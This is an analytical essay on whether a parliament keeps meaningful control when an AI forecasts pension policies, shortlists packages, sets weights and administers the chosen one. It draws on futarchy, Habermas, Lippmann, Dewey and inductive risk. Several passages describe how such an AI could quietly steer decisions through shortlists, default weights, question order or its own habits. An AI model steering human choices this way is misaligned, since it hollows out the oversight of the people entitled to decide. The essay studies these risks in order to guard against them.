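# Do people stay in control if an AI simulates policies and carries out the one they choose?

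## The proposal and what control means

A simulate-and-execute arrangement divides collective decisions between people and an advanced AI system. People set the aims and choose among outcomes. The AI predicts what each possible policy would do and carries out the one people choose. Supporters hope to use a system far more capable than any ministry without handing it the government. Critics doubt that people still decide much if they depend on the system for the forecasts, the list of options, the descriptions and the progress reports.

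In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, replied that he did not believe they should and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, noted that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether they should do more of the analysis and decision-making that people do now. Anyone who favours a simulate-and-execute arrangement accepts machine analysis but rejects machine government, so their position depends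 on keeping the two separate.

### One decision in seven steps

Take a parliament that must reform the state pension. Under the arrangement, the reform goes through a cycle.

1. **Set aims.** Parliament states what it wants, for instance that no pensioner should live in poverty and that the scheme should stop adding to public debt.
2. **Simulate.** The AI predicts what each of a large number of packages would do to pensions, jobs, wages and debt over the coming decades.
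3. **Select options.** The AI picks a few of those packages to put before parliament.
4. **Describe them.** The AI turns the predictions into text, figures and charts that members can read.
5. **Approve one.** Parliament votes.
6. **Execute and report.** The AI collects the contributions, pays the pensions, settles the cases that the law did not foresee, and reports the results.
7. **Revise.** Parliament reads the reports and keeps, amends or repeals the package.

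People set aims, give approval and make revisions. The AI does the rest, and its work provides most of what people know when they vote or revise.

Pensions make a convenient example because one budget identity ties the main choices together. In any year, the money that comes in has to equal the money that goes out:

c × w × W + D = b × R

Here c is the contribution rate, w the average wage, W the number of workers, D the year's borrowing, b the average pension and R the number of pensioners. Changing the retirement age moves people between W and R. Parliament can therefore choose any three of retirement age, contributions, benefits and borrowing, and those three determine the fourth.

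In an invented example, twenty million workers earn 40,000 a year on average and pay 20% of it, which brings in 160 billion. Eight million pensioners draw 22,000 each, which costs 176 billion. The state borrows the missing 16 billion. To stop borrowing, parliament could raise the contribution rate to 22% or cut the average pension to 20,000. It could also raise the retirement age by sixteen months, if each extra year turns 400,000 pensioners into workers and they all find jobs at the average wage. Under the arrangement, the AI predicts whether they would, because this can't be calculated from the identity.

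Twenty possible retirement ages, twenty contribution rates and twenty-five benefit levels combine to make 10,000 pension packages, with borrowing covering any shortfall. The AI simulates all 10,000, shows parliament four, and administers the one parliament chooses.

### Who has proposed it

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, summed up the idea in the title of a 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. People set the direction with a small amount of careful judgement, and competing AIs do the large amount of work needed to act on it. An earlier version of the idea is futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's plan to let people vote on values while betting markets pick the policies. Buterin has since objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of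 Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). Long feedback is a problem for the steering comparison because a driver needs to see fairly soon where the car is going, while the effects of a policy such as pension reform take decades to appear.

The engineer Eric Drexler describes the division of labour in more detail in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He starts from how institutions already manage large projects. Planning teams draw up alternatives, decision-makers choose, operational units carry out bounded tasks on fixed budgets, and monitors look for problems. Institutions can complete projects this way even when nobody understands the whole, as when they send spacecraft to the Moon. Drexler would have several AI models do the planning, competing to produce better plans and sharper criticism, and people with AI advisers would make the choice.

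In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues against merging planning, strategic choice, execution, reporting and auditing into "a single opaque process". The pension AI combines most of these roles. Separating them would help, though perhaps less than it seems. Drexler adds that one very capable model could still fill them all, and a reader of his post pointed out that corporations and totalitarian regimes also have many parts, yet outsiders find it notoriously hard to change their goals. The researcher David Dalrymple's similarly named Open Agency Architecture would add mathematical proof that a plan stays within agreed limits.

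Contributors to AI alignment forums have sketched bolder versions. In one, a superintelligence can only advise. It builds simulations of possible worlds that cannot alter the real one, people explore them and choose, and they keep the power to change the system or switch it off. In another, the system interviews every citizen, builds a profile of each person's values, and computes which policy best fits a weighted average of those values. The scheme's inventor holds that humanity still decides what it wants. But citizens never approve a policy under this scheme, and the claim that the simulate-and-execute arrangement keeps people in charge depends on that approval.

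### The case for it

People judge outcomes better than they judge mechanisms. A 58-year-old nurse may have no opinion on how contribution rates affect wages, but a firm one on whether she would work another sixteen months to keep 2,000 a year of pension. In elections, she mostly chooses between parties and their programmes, and has to guess what those programmes would do. With good forecasts, she and her representatives could vote on the outcomes instead.

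Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one. A member of parliament who could never have found a given package among the 10,000 can still confirm in a few minutes that it balances. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use this idea in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a general framework for handing tasks to AI systems. They argue that delegation needs little trust if the person delegating can easily verify the result, as with a mathematical proof. They add that work that is hard to verify needs a trusted delegate or expensive oversight, and that irreversible work needs tighter safeguards. Pension reform is both hard to verify and hard to reverse. An auditor can check this year's balance, but nobody can check a forecast of poverty in 2060 until 2060, and people who worked longer because of the reform cannot have those years back. Ease of checking is therefore a much stronger reason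 to trust the package's arithmetic than its predictions. Having rival models criticize each other's forecasts would make the predictions easier to trust, which is a good reason to prefer Drexler's version to a single system.

The AI also has no vote, and parliament can reject all four packages, demand others or change its aims. Legislators already depend on finance ministries and actuaries, who choose the assumptions, draft the options, and have careers and ambitions of their own. It is fair to compare the arrangement with this existing practice, not with an imaginary parliament that works everything out for itself. An AI that can test any package a member suggests might well give legislators more choice than they have now.

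A vote among a few options conveys little about the voter's preferences. Another reader of Drexler's post estimated that someone who picked one proposal out of four billion would reveal only 32 bits of information about their preferences, because 32 yes-or-no answers can single out one item among about four billion. A serious proposal contains thousands of bits. By the same count, a vote among four pension packages conveys 2 bits. Singling out one package among 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, so the AI settles the other 11.3 when it chooses the shortlist.

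Counting bits makes the vote look weaker than it is. The number of bits depends on how many alternatives a choice rules out, not on how much those alternatives matter, and the AI may use most of its 11.3 bits to discard packages that nobody would want. Parliament also conveys information when it sets its aims. Still, the reader's remedy of letting people repeatedly compare two proposals at a time is worth having. Each comparison adds at most one bit, so fourteen well-chosen ones could in principle pick out any of the 10,000.

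### An early form of the worry

In December 1948 the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* (Triclot, *La machine à gouverner*, 2010). His article, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), imagined a "machine à gouverner", or governing machine, that would gather data on production and markets, predict the most likely course of events and find the most favourable decision. The state that owned it would be the best-informed player in every game, and could leave the others to choose between ruin and cooperating with the plan, without any violence. Dubarle doubted that the predictions would stay stable, because people react to results and so change the rules of the game. He thought they could be stable if most players were unaware and the informed ones exploited this, or if the players willingly deferred to a privileged few.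 Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950. He thought the machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, but feared that some people would use it to increase their control over the rest. He also warned that a machine that learns will not necessarily make decisions that we would have made or would accept. Machines are no longer so crude, so both warnings still apply.

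### Tracking, tracing and authority

Judging whether parliament controls the pension reform requires a stricter standard than the right to vote on it. That standard is usually called meaningful human control. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013, in a report on British weapon systems, and Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, find that it still has no universally accepted definition. In an influential account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop, but lacks the information or the options to influence anything that matters. The paper sets out two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

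A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would have changed to match if either had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Its results were good, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A pension AI could fail in the same way. Suppose parliament wants to protect people in heavy manual work, and the AI has learned to favour packages that protect low earners. This works as long as builders earn little. Once their wages rise, the packages stop protecting them, although parliament's reasons have not changed. Parliament could check for such a fault by changing one aim or one fact and seeing whether the shortlist changes as it should.

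Tracing concerns responsibility. For any outcome, it must be possible to find at least one person in the chain of design and operation who properly understood the system and can answer for what it did. That person may have acted long before the outcome. A drunk driver answers for a crash because of the earlier decision to drink, and a pilot has a duty to check the aircraft's automatic systems before relying on them. If the designers have made a proper check impossible, responsibility moves back to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also cite a philosophical case in which a captain tells a man called Jim to select one prisoner to be shot, or he will have them all shot. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility to the captain, who constructed the choice. Members who vote for the least bad of four packages and cannot ask for a fifth are in something like Jim's position.

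The account is too permissive for collective decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to track human reasons but do not specify whose, and they allow for those of designers and programmers as well as legislators. On that reading, a pension AI that faithfully followed the preferences of the company that built it might meet the requirement. For a public decision, the reasons must be those of the people entitled to decide, and the people to whom the outcome traces back must have been able to change it as well as understand it.

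Even then, control does not guarantee a good result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. They also argue that achieving good goals is not enough to show that a system is under control. Generous and solvent pensions, for example, would not show that parliament had controlled the reform.

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, while real authority is effective influence over it. A minister who signs whatever the department puts on the desk has formal authority, but the officials who wrote the paper have much of the real authority. Under the simulate-and-execute arrangement, parliament keeps all of the formal authority because the AI has no vote. Parliament's real authority depends on whether members can tell a weak forecast from a sound one, whether they can get a fifth package if they want it, and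 whether a vote to change course alters what the AI then does. Liu and Xu make the last point with a medical example, in which a doctor disputes an AI's diagnosis and the system must allow a correction and then act on it.

Parliament can give up some real authority and still be in control. Its members don't need to rerun 10,000 simulations, just as they don't need to audit every table from the finance ministry. But if a different shortlist, drawn from the same simulations under the same aims, would have led the same members to pass a different law, then whoever drew up the shortlist made part of the decision, even if the vote was free.

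## Choosing the aims: can ends be separated from means?

Before the AI can pick four pension packages out of 10,000, parliament has to tell it what counts as a good one. Under the simulate-and-execute arrangement, choosing these aims is a separate job from working out how to achieve them. Political theorists have argued for a century about whether the two jobs can be cleanly separated, mostly when writing about human experts rather than AI.

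### Three models of expertise

In 1963 the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three ways for science and politics to work together. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of policy paths*, restate them in terms of who chooses a policy's aims and who chooses its means.

| Model | Who chooses the aims | Who chooses the means | What politicians do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | Experts | Experts | Turn the experts' proposals into law |
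| Decisionist | Politicians | Experts, supposedly without making value judgements | Set the aims, then enact the means |
| Pragmatic | Experts, politicians and the public, through discussion | The same people, through the same discussion | Decide and legislate after the discussion |

The simulate-and-execute arrangement is close to the decisionist model, with the AI as the expert. Unlike that model, it also lets parliament vote on the means, though only on the packages that reach the shortlist.

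Habermas rejected both the technocratic and the decisionist models. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he objected that decisionists treat values as preferences that no argument can change, so politicians can only pick between them or add them up. Technocrats treat some goals, such as growth or stability, as "objective necessities", and nobody then debates what kind of growth or stability people want. A government could do this by announcing that its pension scheme has to be solvent. Few people would disagree, but a scheme can be solvent with high pensions or low ones, and at the expense of the young or the old.

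However, control by politicians is not always the most effective arrangement. Sager (2007), in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, compared the models using a survey of alcohol prevention policy in the Swiss cantons. Cantons where administrators dominated had broad and adequate policy designs. Cantons delivered more where either scientists or politicians had strong influence, and the best combination overall was a dominant administration with close ties to science. This is some evidence that experts with wide discretion can be effective, but it doesn't show whether the cantons did what their citizens wanted.

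### Lippmann, Dewey and Christiano

The American journalist Walter Lippmann thought that facts and policy could stay separate if different people handled them. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he pictured the ideal executive at a desk with a single typed sheet, ready to approve or reject what it proposed. He thought the world had become too large for any minister or voter to know firsthand, so experts had to report on it. For example, a foreign ministry's Asia specialists should find out what people in China and Japan thought and were likely to do. They should have no policy of their own and leave that choice to the minister.

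Lippmann knew that whoever supplies the facts also affects the decision. Infant death rates often fell after cities published comparative figures, because officials and voters had not been thinking about those babies before. The subtler the considerations in a decision, he wrote, "the more irresponsible power the expert wields". He expected experts to enjoy this power and to be tempted to pass on only the facts they thought appropriate. The only institutional safeguard he saw was to separate the staff who investigate from the staff who execute, with different recruitment, different heads and, if possible, different budgets. A single AI that both makes the pension forecasts and pays the pensions breaks this rule. Two systems from rival developers would come closer to following it, if neither gained from the other's success.

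The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but not his remedy. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he argued that if the masses have no chance to tell the experts what they need, government by experts becomes an oligarchy run in the interests of the few. In his best-known example, the wearer of a shoe knows that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. This apparent division between ends and means only works if the wearer can tell the shoemaker about the pinch, try on the mended shoe and complain again.

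Dewey's later philosophy makes the objection more general. As Edenhofer and Kowarsch summarize it, an inquiry begins when people notice a problem. They analyse it, set objectives, and then think of means. Next they work out what the means would do, including side effects, and reconsider both the objectives and the means. After acting, they compare the real consequences with the expected ones and revise again. People have to revisit their objectives because they chose them with only a rough idea of what they would have to give up. The 58-year-old nurse may want to protect pensions whatever it takes, and find out how much she wants this only when she learns that it would take 800 a year from her daughter's wages.

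The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends the division of labour on democratic grounds in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Citizens can't all master pension finance, but they can judge what their society should aim for. On his view, they still rule as equals if they have an equal say over those aims and if politicians, officials and experts faithfully pursue them.

Dewey's point does not refute this, because citizens can still be the ones who choose when they know what they would have to sacrifice for their aims. But it does make their task harder, because they have to decide how much of one aim to give up for another and need the experts' forecasts to do it. They also need some way to tell whether the experts are pursuing the aims faithfully, which is difficult if the same experts provide most of the evidence.

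### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Robin Hanson's futarchy is the purest form of the split between ends and means. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson, 2000) starts from the claim that democracies often adopt policies that someone already knew to be bad. In *Futarchy*, he rejects putting the experts in charge because they might then serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. He would use betting markets instead, in six steps.

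1. Elected representatives define a number, W, that measures national welfare.
2. Somebody pays a fee to propose a policy, N, as a replacement for the status quo, Q.
3. Traders bet on W in two markets. The first cancels every trade unless N becomes law, and the second cancels every trade unless Q stays in place.
4. The price in the first market gives an estimate of E[W|N], the welfare that traders expect if the policy passes. The price in the second gives E[W|Q], the welfare they expect if it does not.
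5. If E[W|N] is clearly higher than E[W|Q], the policy becomes law without a vote.
6. Independent agencies later measure W, and the bets pay out.

Suppose W runs from 0 to 1, and N raises pension contributions. If the price is 0.62 in the first market and 0.60 in the second, contributions go up. A trader who thinks the reform would bring welfare of only 0.58 can sell at 0.62 and expect to make 0.04 on each contract. These sales push the price down, so the expected profit gives anyone who sees an error a reason to correct it.

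Hanson cites a good record for prediction markets. They came closer than major polls to the results of American presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons, and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales in six of eight cases. But bets on elections and printer sales pay out within months, and traders learn from the results. A bet on a pension reform would pay out much later. Hanson suggests measuring welfare over the next twenty years and adding a term for welfare as the government defines it at the end of that period. This makes the wait finite but still very long.

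Writing in BBC Focus (2009), Hanson said that citizens can keep control of national ends while relying on better information about means, if it is possible to decide afterwards how well a policy worked. His own paper shows how much the definition of W would have to cover. A simple W might be a discounted average of the square root of GDP. A fairer one might add up a separate figure for each region, age group or income group, and Hanson notes that changing the groups' weights could produce affirmative action or discrimination. In a footnote he suggests a 10% weight for any person anywhere, and 50% for allies, possible children and likely migrants, so whoever set the weights would decide much of foreign, family and immigration policy.

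Representatives could also hide means inside the measure. If W rises steeply whenever the state builds a certain road, traders must conclude that building the road raises welfare. Hanson would let courts strike down definitions like this one. A low retirement age is harder to judge than the road, because some people see it as a means of protecting health, while others want a long retirement for its own sake. A court could not decide whether it belonged in W without taking sides in that political argument.

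W could also be wrong. Hanson accepts that traders would favour any policy that raised measured welfare, even if it did not raise real welfare. He proposes another market to block a policy if traders expect it to lower welfare as representatives will define it a year later. In effect, traders would bet on how people will revise their ends. Hanson grants that this might give more power to representatives who know which revisions are coming.

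### Replacing the market with an AI

An AI could supply the two estimates in place of the traders, and in some ways it would do the job better. It could assess 10,000 pension packages separately, while no market could attract enough traders to price them all. It could also give reasons for its estimates, which a market price doesn't provide.

An AI simulation might also avoid a statistical problem with these markets, whose prices can reflect the reasons for a decision rather than its effects. Hanson's example is a company that decides whether to keep its chief executive by looking at share prices conditional on each decision. Investors may expect a high price if the board keeps her, but only because a board with private good news is more likely to keep her. Similarly, traders might link generous pensions with high welfare because parliament grants them only in a boom. Hanson would address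 this by letting well-informed insiders trade or by giving the market direct control of the decision. An AI could simulate adopting generous pensions in an otherwise unchanged economy, though its answer would only be as good as its model.

If a single AI forecaster replaced the market, the main loss would be that people could no longer correct mistakes by betting against prices they think are wrong. One flaw in the AI's training could also affect every estimate. Hanson wants several independent agencies to measure W, which determines the payouts, so that traders never judge their own forecasts. An AI that forecasts, executes and reports would be judging its own. Both problems would shrink if rival AIs traded in the market and separate agencies settled the bets, an arrangement close to Buterin's competing engines.

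The simulate-and-execute arrangement also has an advantage over futarchy, whether or not futarchy uses an AI. In futarchy, a policy becomes law once the estimates favour it. Here, parliament votes on the package, so members can still reject it if they see that the measure behind the estimates leaves out something they care about.

### Turning "adequate and fair" into numbers

Suppose parliament instructs the AI to "keep pensions adequate and fair". The three reforms from the earlier example all close the 16 billion gap. The higher contribution rate costs each worker 800 a year, and the pension cut costs each pensioner 2,000. Both take 16 billion in total, so they rank equally if money counts the same no matter who loses it.

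The third reform, raising the retirement age by sixteen months, means that about 533,000 people are at work at any one time who would otherwise have retired. Each gives up a pension of 22,000 and takes home 32,000 after contributions, a gain of 10,000. An AI that counted only money would therefore choose this reform every time, since it makes nobody poorer. To count what these people lose, someone has to put a value, v, on a year of retirement:

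cost of raising the retirement age = 533,333 × (v − 10,000)

At a value of 40,000, the cost is 16 billion, and all three reforms tie. Small, reasonable changes to the weights then determine which one ranks first.

| How the losses count | Raise contributions | Cut pensions | Raise retirement age | Best package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pension cuts count 1.2 times; a year of retirement is worth 45,000 | 16.0 billion | 19.2 billion | 18.7 billion | Raise contributions |
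| Extra contributions count 1.2 times; a year of retirement is worth 45,000 | 19.2 billion | 16.0 billion | 18.7 billion | Cut pensions |
| Pension cuts count 1.2 times; a year of retirement is worth 35,000 | 16.0 billion | 19.2 billion | 13.3 billion | Raise retirement age |

There is a decent argument for each row. Pensioners are poorer than workers, so losing the same sum hurts them more, and Hanson's square root gives almost exactly this weight of 1.2 for an income of 22,000 compared with one of 32,000. In the workers' favor, they would pay a higher rate than their parents did for a pension that is no bigger. People also value a year of retirement differently, and a roofer may well value it more than an accountant does.

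Parliament's instruction fits all three rows. Whoever sets the weights, whether the AI, a civil servant or a programmer, therefore chooses between taxing the young, cutting the incomes of the old and making people work longer, even if all the AI's forecasts are perfect. They make this choice even without a hidden agenda, because an optimizer can't run without weights and using a default weight of 1 is also a choice.

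A good remedy for part of this is for the AI to show parliament where the answer changes and leave the weights blank. If all money counts equally, members only have to agree on whether a year of retirement is worth more than 40,000, not on whether it is worth 42,000 or 60,000. Politicians can argue about that in public, and voters can follow the argument. This gets harder with more aims, because thirty aims make 435 pairs to trade off, and someone will have to decide which of those trade-offs parliament sees.

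### Using AI to ask people what they want

Citizens could settle more of the weights themselves if it were easier to ask them. The best-known attempt to use AI for this is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might share, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings and shows the group the top-ranked statement. Members then criticize it, and the system writes a revised version.

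The experiments involved 5,734 people. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. Tessler and colleagues replicated the results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public. The preference for the AI's statements was modest, but a machine that can match a human mediator can serve far more groups.

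One criticism is that participants write to the machine and not to each other, so nobody has to answer anybody else's reasons, which is the part of deliberation that Habermas valued most. Another is that the system does not check facts, so a group can agree on a pension plan whose figures don't add up. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) add in *HABERMOLT* that people still have to read, write and come back, so their attention limits how many can take part.

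Their own platform, Habermolt, removes that limit by having AI agents deliberate for people. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on what it learns, and writes opinions on the user's behalf, often when the user is away. Agents can propose consensus statements, and every agent ranks all of them. The Schulze method, a voting rule, then picks a winner by comparing the statements in pairs. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and the platform recalculates the result.

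Low and colleagues studied 140 deliberations and found that the opinions agents wrote on their own were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after interviewing users on the topic (0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same phrase. Longer notes on a user did not make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, but it suggests that a language model may fill gaps in what it knows about people with its own habits. If that happened with pension aims, the weights could come from the AI even though every citizen had an agent.

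The platform also tended to produce vague statements. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of writing a consensus and found that the most representative were not the most useful to a policymaker. The statement that wins on Habermolt scored only about 2 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on it, while a summary that an AI wrote with instructions to be specific scored 3 to 4. It is unclear how much of the agents' support the specific summary lost, because two AI judges estimated very different win rates for it against a plain summary, 26% and 87%. A vague statement such as "Keep pensions adequate and fair" would do very well in a search for consensus because it doesn't mention the weights that people disagree about.

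Finally, users rarely corrected their agents. Only 8 of the 91 people whose hosted agents had submitted opinions ever revised one. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys attribute this partly to low stakes, since people have little reason to check an agent if the outcome changes nothing. People would probably take more care over their own pensions. Even so, a right to correct the system is weak protection if so few people use it.

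Low and Duys also describe how an interview can shape the answer. A parent who is asked about children's mental health online leans towards banning social media for under-15s, but the same parent leans against a ban when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. An AI that asks about poverty in old age before it asks about young people's wages could shift the weights in the same way. Randomizing the order of the questions and publishing them would help people detect this.

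### Can revising the aims save the division?

Edenhofer and Kowarsch build on the pragmatic model so that experts can inform policy without ruling. They designed their version for large environmental assessments. Researchers and the people affected define the problem together. The researchers then map several routes, each combining aims and means, and describe their intended effects and side effects. After a public debate, politicians decide. Researchers later study what the policy did, and the cycle begins again. In climate policy, for example, large-scale bioenergy might raise food prices, which would be a reason to reconsider the temperature target as well as the fuel.

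Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that this kind of mapping takes immense effort and that many researchers don't want to do it. An AI that can simulate 10,000 packages would remove much of the labour, so it could make their model far more practical than it was in 2015.

The pension example shows how revision might go. Parliament starts with the weights in the last row of the table, and the AI recommends a later retirement age. It then reports that a third of the 533,000 people affected do heavy manual work. Members decide that a year of retirement is worth 60,000 to this third and still 35,000 to the rest, an average of 43,333. The cost of a later retirement age rises from 13.3 to 17.8 billion, so raising contributions, at 16 billion, becomes the best package. Parliament has changed its mind for a good reason, as Dewey thought it should.

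But it did so because the AI divided the 533,000 by occupation. A report of their average health might have hidden the problem, and parliament would then have kept both its weights and the later retirement age. Edenhofer and Kowarsch would involve affected people early because researchers alone are likely to miss some important consequences. A builders' union would ask about heavy work even if the AI's report left it out. This helps only if the union can put questions to the system before parliament votes and have someone else check the answers.

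It is also hard to tell whether people have learned something or been steered. When a user edits an opinion on Habermolt, the platform can't distinguish a correction of the agent's mistake from a change of mind. Similarly, a parliament that drops an aim after reading a forecast may have discovered that the aim requires too many sacrifices, or it may have believed a bad forecast. Members could test this by having a rival system make its own forecast and seeing whether they would still drop the aim. Waiting for real results would be a better test but a very slow one, so most revisions will rest on simulations.

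Repeated revision therefore improves people's aims, but it doesn't separate ends from means as cleanly as the decisionist model does. Every round gives the AI another chance to influence what people want by telling them what they would have to give up to get it. People can accept that influence and still control the aims, as they do when they take a doctor's advice. But they need to decide for themselves how much weight each aim gets, and to have sources other than the AI for finding out which drawbacks it has left out.

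## Simulating the policies: judgements built into a model

Even a parliament that sets every weight itself depends on the AI to predict what each package would do. To produce those predictions, someone has to draw the system boundary, set out the causal structure, pick the parameters, define the objective, search through the possible policies and prepare the output. The facts leave room for choice at every step, and the choices often favour one group over another.

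### Six steps to a forecast

The system boundary separates what the model calculates from what it ignores. Suppose parliament raises the retirement age, and a fifth of the 533,000 people affected are too ill to work and claim a disability benefit of 18,000 a year instead. In a model of the pension scheme alone, the reform closes 15.1 billion of the 16 billion gap. In a model of all public spending, the disability benefits cost 1.9 billion, so the reform closes only 13.2 billion.

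The choice of which emissions to count can reverse a result. Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) means growing plants, which take carbon dioxide out of the air, turning them into energy, and burying the carbon dioxide released. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of assessing ethanol factories that do this. If the assessment counts only the emissions from capturing and burying the gas, a factory removes 2% to 13% less than it captures. If it also counts the emissions from growing the crops, converting the land and making the ethanol, a factory can emit 1.68 tonnes for every tonne it captures.

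The causal structure sets out what affects what. Higher pension contributions might reduce wages, profits or the number of jobs. Older people who stay at work might delay the promotion of younger colleagues, or they might create work for them by spending their wages. Leaving a link out is also an assumption, because it sets the link's strength to zero.

Parameters are the numbers that set the strength of each link, such as the share of the 533,000 who would find jobs. Past reforms offer some evidence, but they happened in other decades or countries, so a careful modeller will end up with a range. Choosing a figure from the top of that range instead of the bottom can make a later retirement age look worthwhile rather than cruel.

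The objective turns the predicted results into a score. Small changes to the weights were enough to change the best pension package, and the same thing happens in a working AI system. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, built a simulator that looks for ways to reduce harms from generative AI, such as political manipulation. Members of the public proposed actions that governments, companies or schools could take. A language model rewrites short stories about the harm as if some of these actions were in force, and then rates how much less harmful the stories have become. The simulator scores each set of actions as

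F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the predicted fall in harm, C the cost that experts expect, D the public's support, and α, β and γ the weights. With equal weights, it recommended only one or two cheap and popular actions. When harm was all that counted, it recommended eleven on average, including some that the experts thought unlawful or impossible.

The next step is to search for good combinations of actions, and the search can rarely cover all of them. The 31 actions against political manipulation combine in more than two billion ways. Except in runs that ignored cost, Barnett and colleagues dropped any action that even one member of their team judged unworkable. That left 22 actions, which allow one in every 512 of the original combinations. The team dropped legal action against news organizations that spread fake news, for example, because they thought it incompatible with a free press,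 which is a reasonable judgement but a political one. The simulator then looked for good combinations by repeatedly mixing the best ones it had found. This method doesn't always find the best answer, and different runs with the same weights often produced different recommendations.

A large search also tends to favour packages whose benefits were overestimated. Suppose all 10,000 pension packages were equally good, and the forecasts of their yearly savings had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 billion. On average, the package with the highest forecast would save 3.9 billion less per year than predicted. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The effect is weaker in practice because similar packages tend to share errors, but parliament still has a reason to distrust a package that looks far better than all the others.

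Finally, the output reduces each run to a few figures. One figure would hide the uncertainty, but people shown three may take the middle one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reports that experts at a 2007 meeting chose to publish four pathways partly because users tend to treat the middle one of an odd number as the best estimate.

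### How much evidence is enough?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

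Suppose the pension AI has to decide whether to assume that older workers will find jobs. Let p be the probability that they will, A the harm done by assuming so wrongly, and B the harm done by wrongly assuming that they won't. Assuming that they will find jobs does less expected harm if

(1 − p) × A < p × B, which means p > A / (A + B)

If both mistakes are equally bad, a probability above 50% is enough. If leaving older people with neither a job nor a pension is nine times as bad as charging workers more than necessary, the probability has to be above 90%. So at a probability of 75%, two modellers with the same evidence but different values would build different models.

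The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each one is and let other people apply their values. This suits an AI well, because it can run a simulation thousands of times with different parameters and report the whole spread of results. A human team with a deadline usually has to settle for a few cases.

But the probability depends on earlier judgements. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), gives the example of research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers counted different numbers of tumours. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours lowers the risk of missing a danger to the public but raises the risk of regulating industry needlessly. Any probability of cancer that someone later calculates from the slides will reflect that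 choice. A pension AI faces the same problem when it decides whether a 63-year-old who drives a taxi two days a week is "in work".

Jeffrey's advice therefore reduces the number of hidden judgements but doesn't eliminate them. Douglas sets a useful limit on those that remain, which is that values may affect how much evidence we demand but mustn't replace it. A pension AI may require strong evidence before it assumes that older workers will find jobs, but it mustn't assume they will because parliament would like the reform to work.

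### What is a distant loss worth today?

In a long-range model, one parameter can matter more than all the others. Economists use a discount rate, r, to convert a loss L that occurs in t years into a value today:

present value = L / (1 + r)^t

A loss of 1 trillion dollars in 100 years is worth about 249 billion today at a discount rate of 1.4%, and about 4.7 billion at 5.5%. At the lower rate, it would be worth spending 53 times as much now to prevent the same loss.

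These rates come from a dispute over climate change between two economists. Nicholas Stern led a review for the British government in 2006, and William Nordhaus built one of the first models to combine the economy with the climate. Both worked from the same formula:

r = δ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The parameter η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, and δ measures how much less a person's welfare counts just because it comes later. Stern saw no good reason to count future people for less, except the small chance that they will never exist, so he set δ at 0.1%. Nordhaus thought the discount rate should match the returns people get on their investments. The table shows how much of the gap comes from each part of the formula.

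| Assumptions | δ | η | g | r | Value today of 1 trillion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 249 billion |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's δ | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | 63 billion |
| Nordhaus, with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | 18 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | 4.7 billion |

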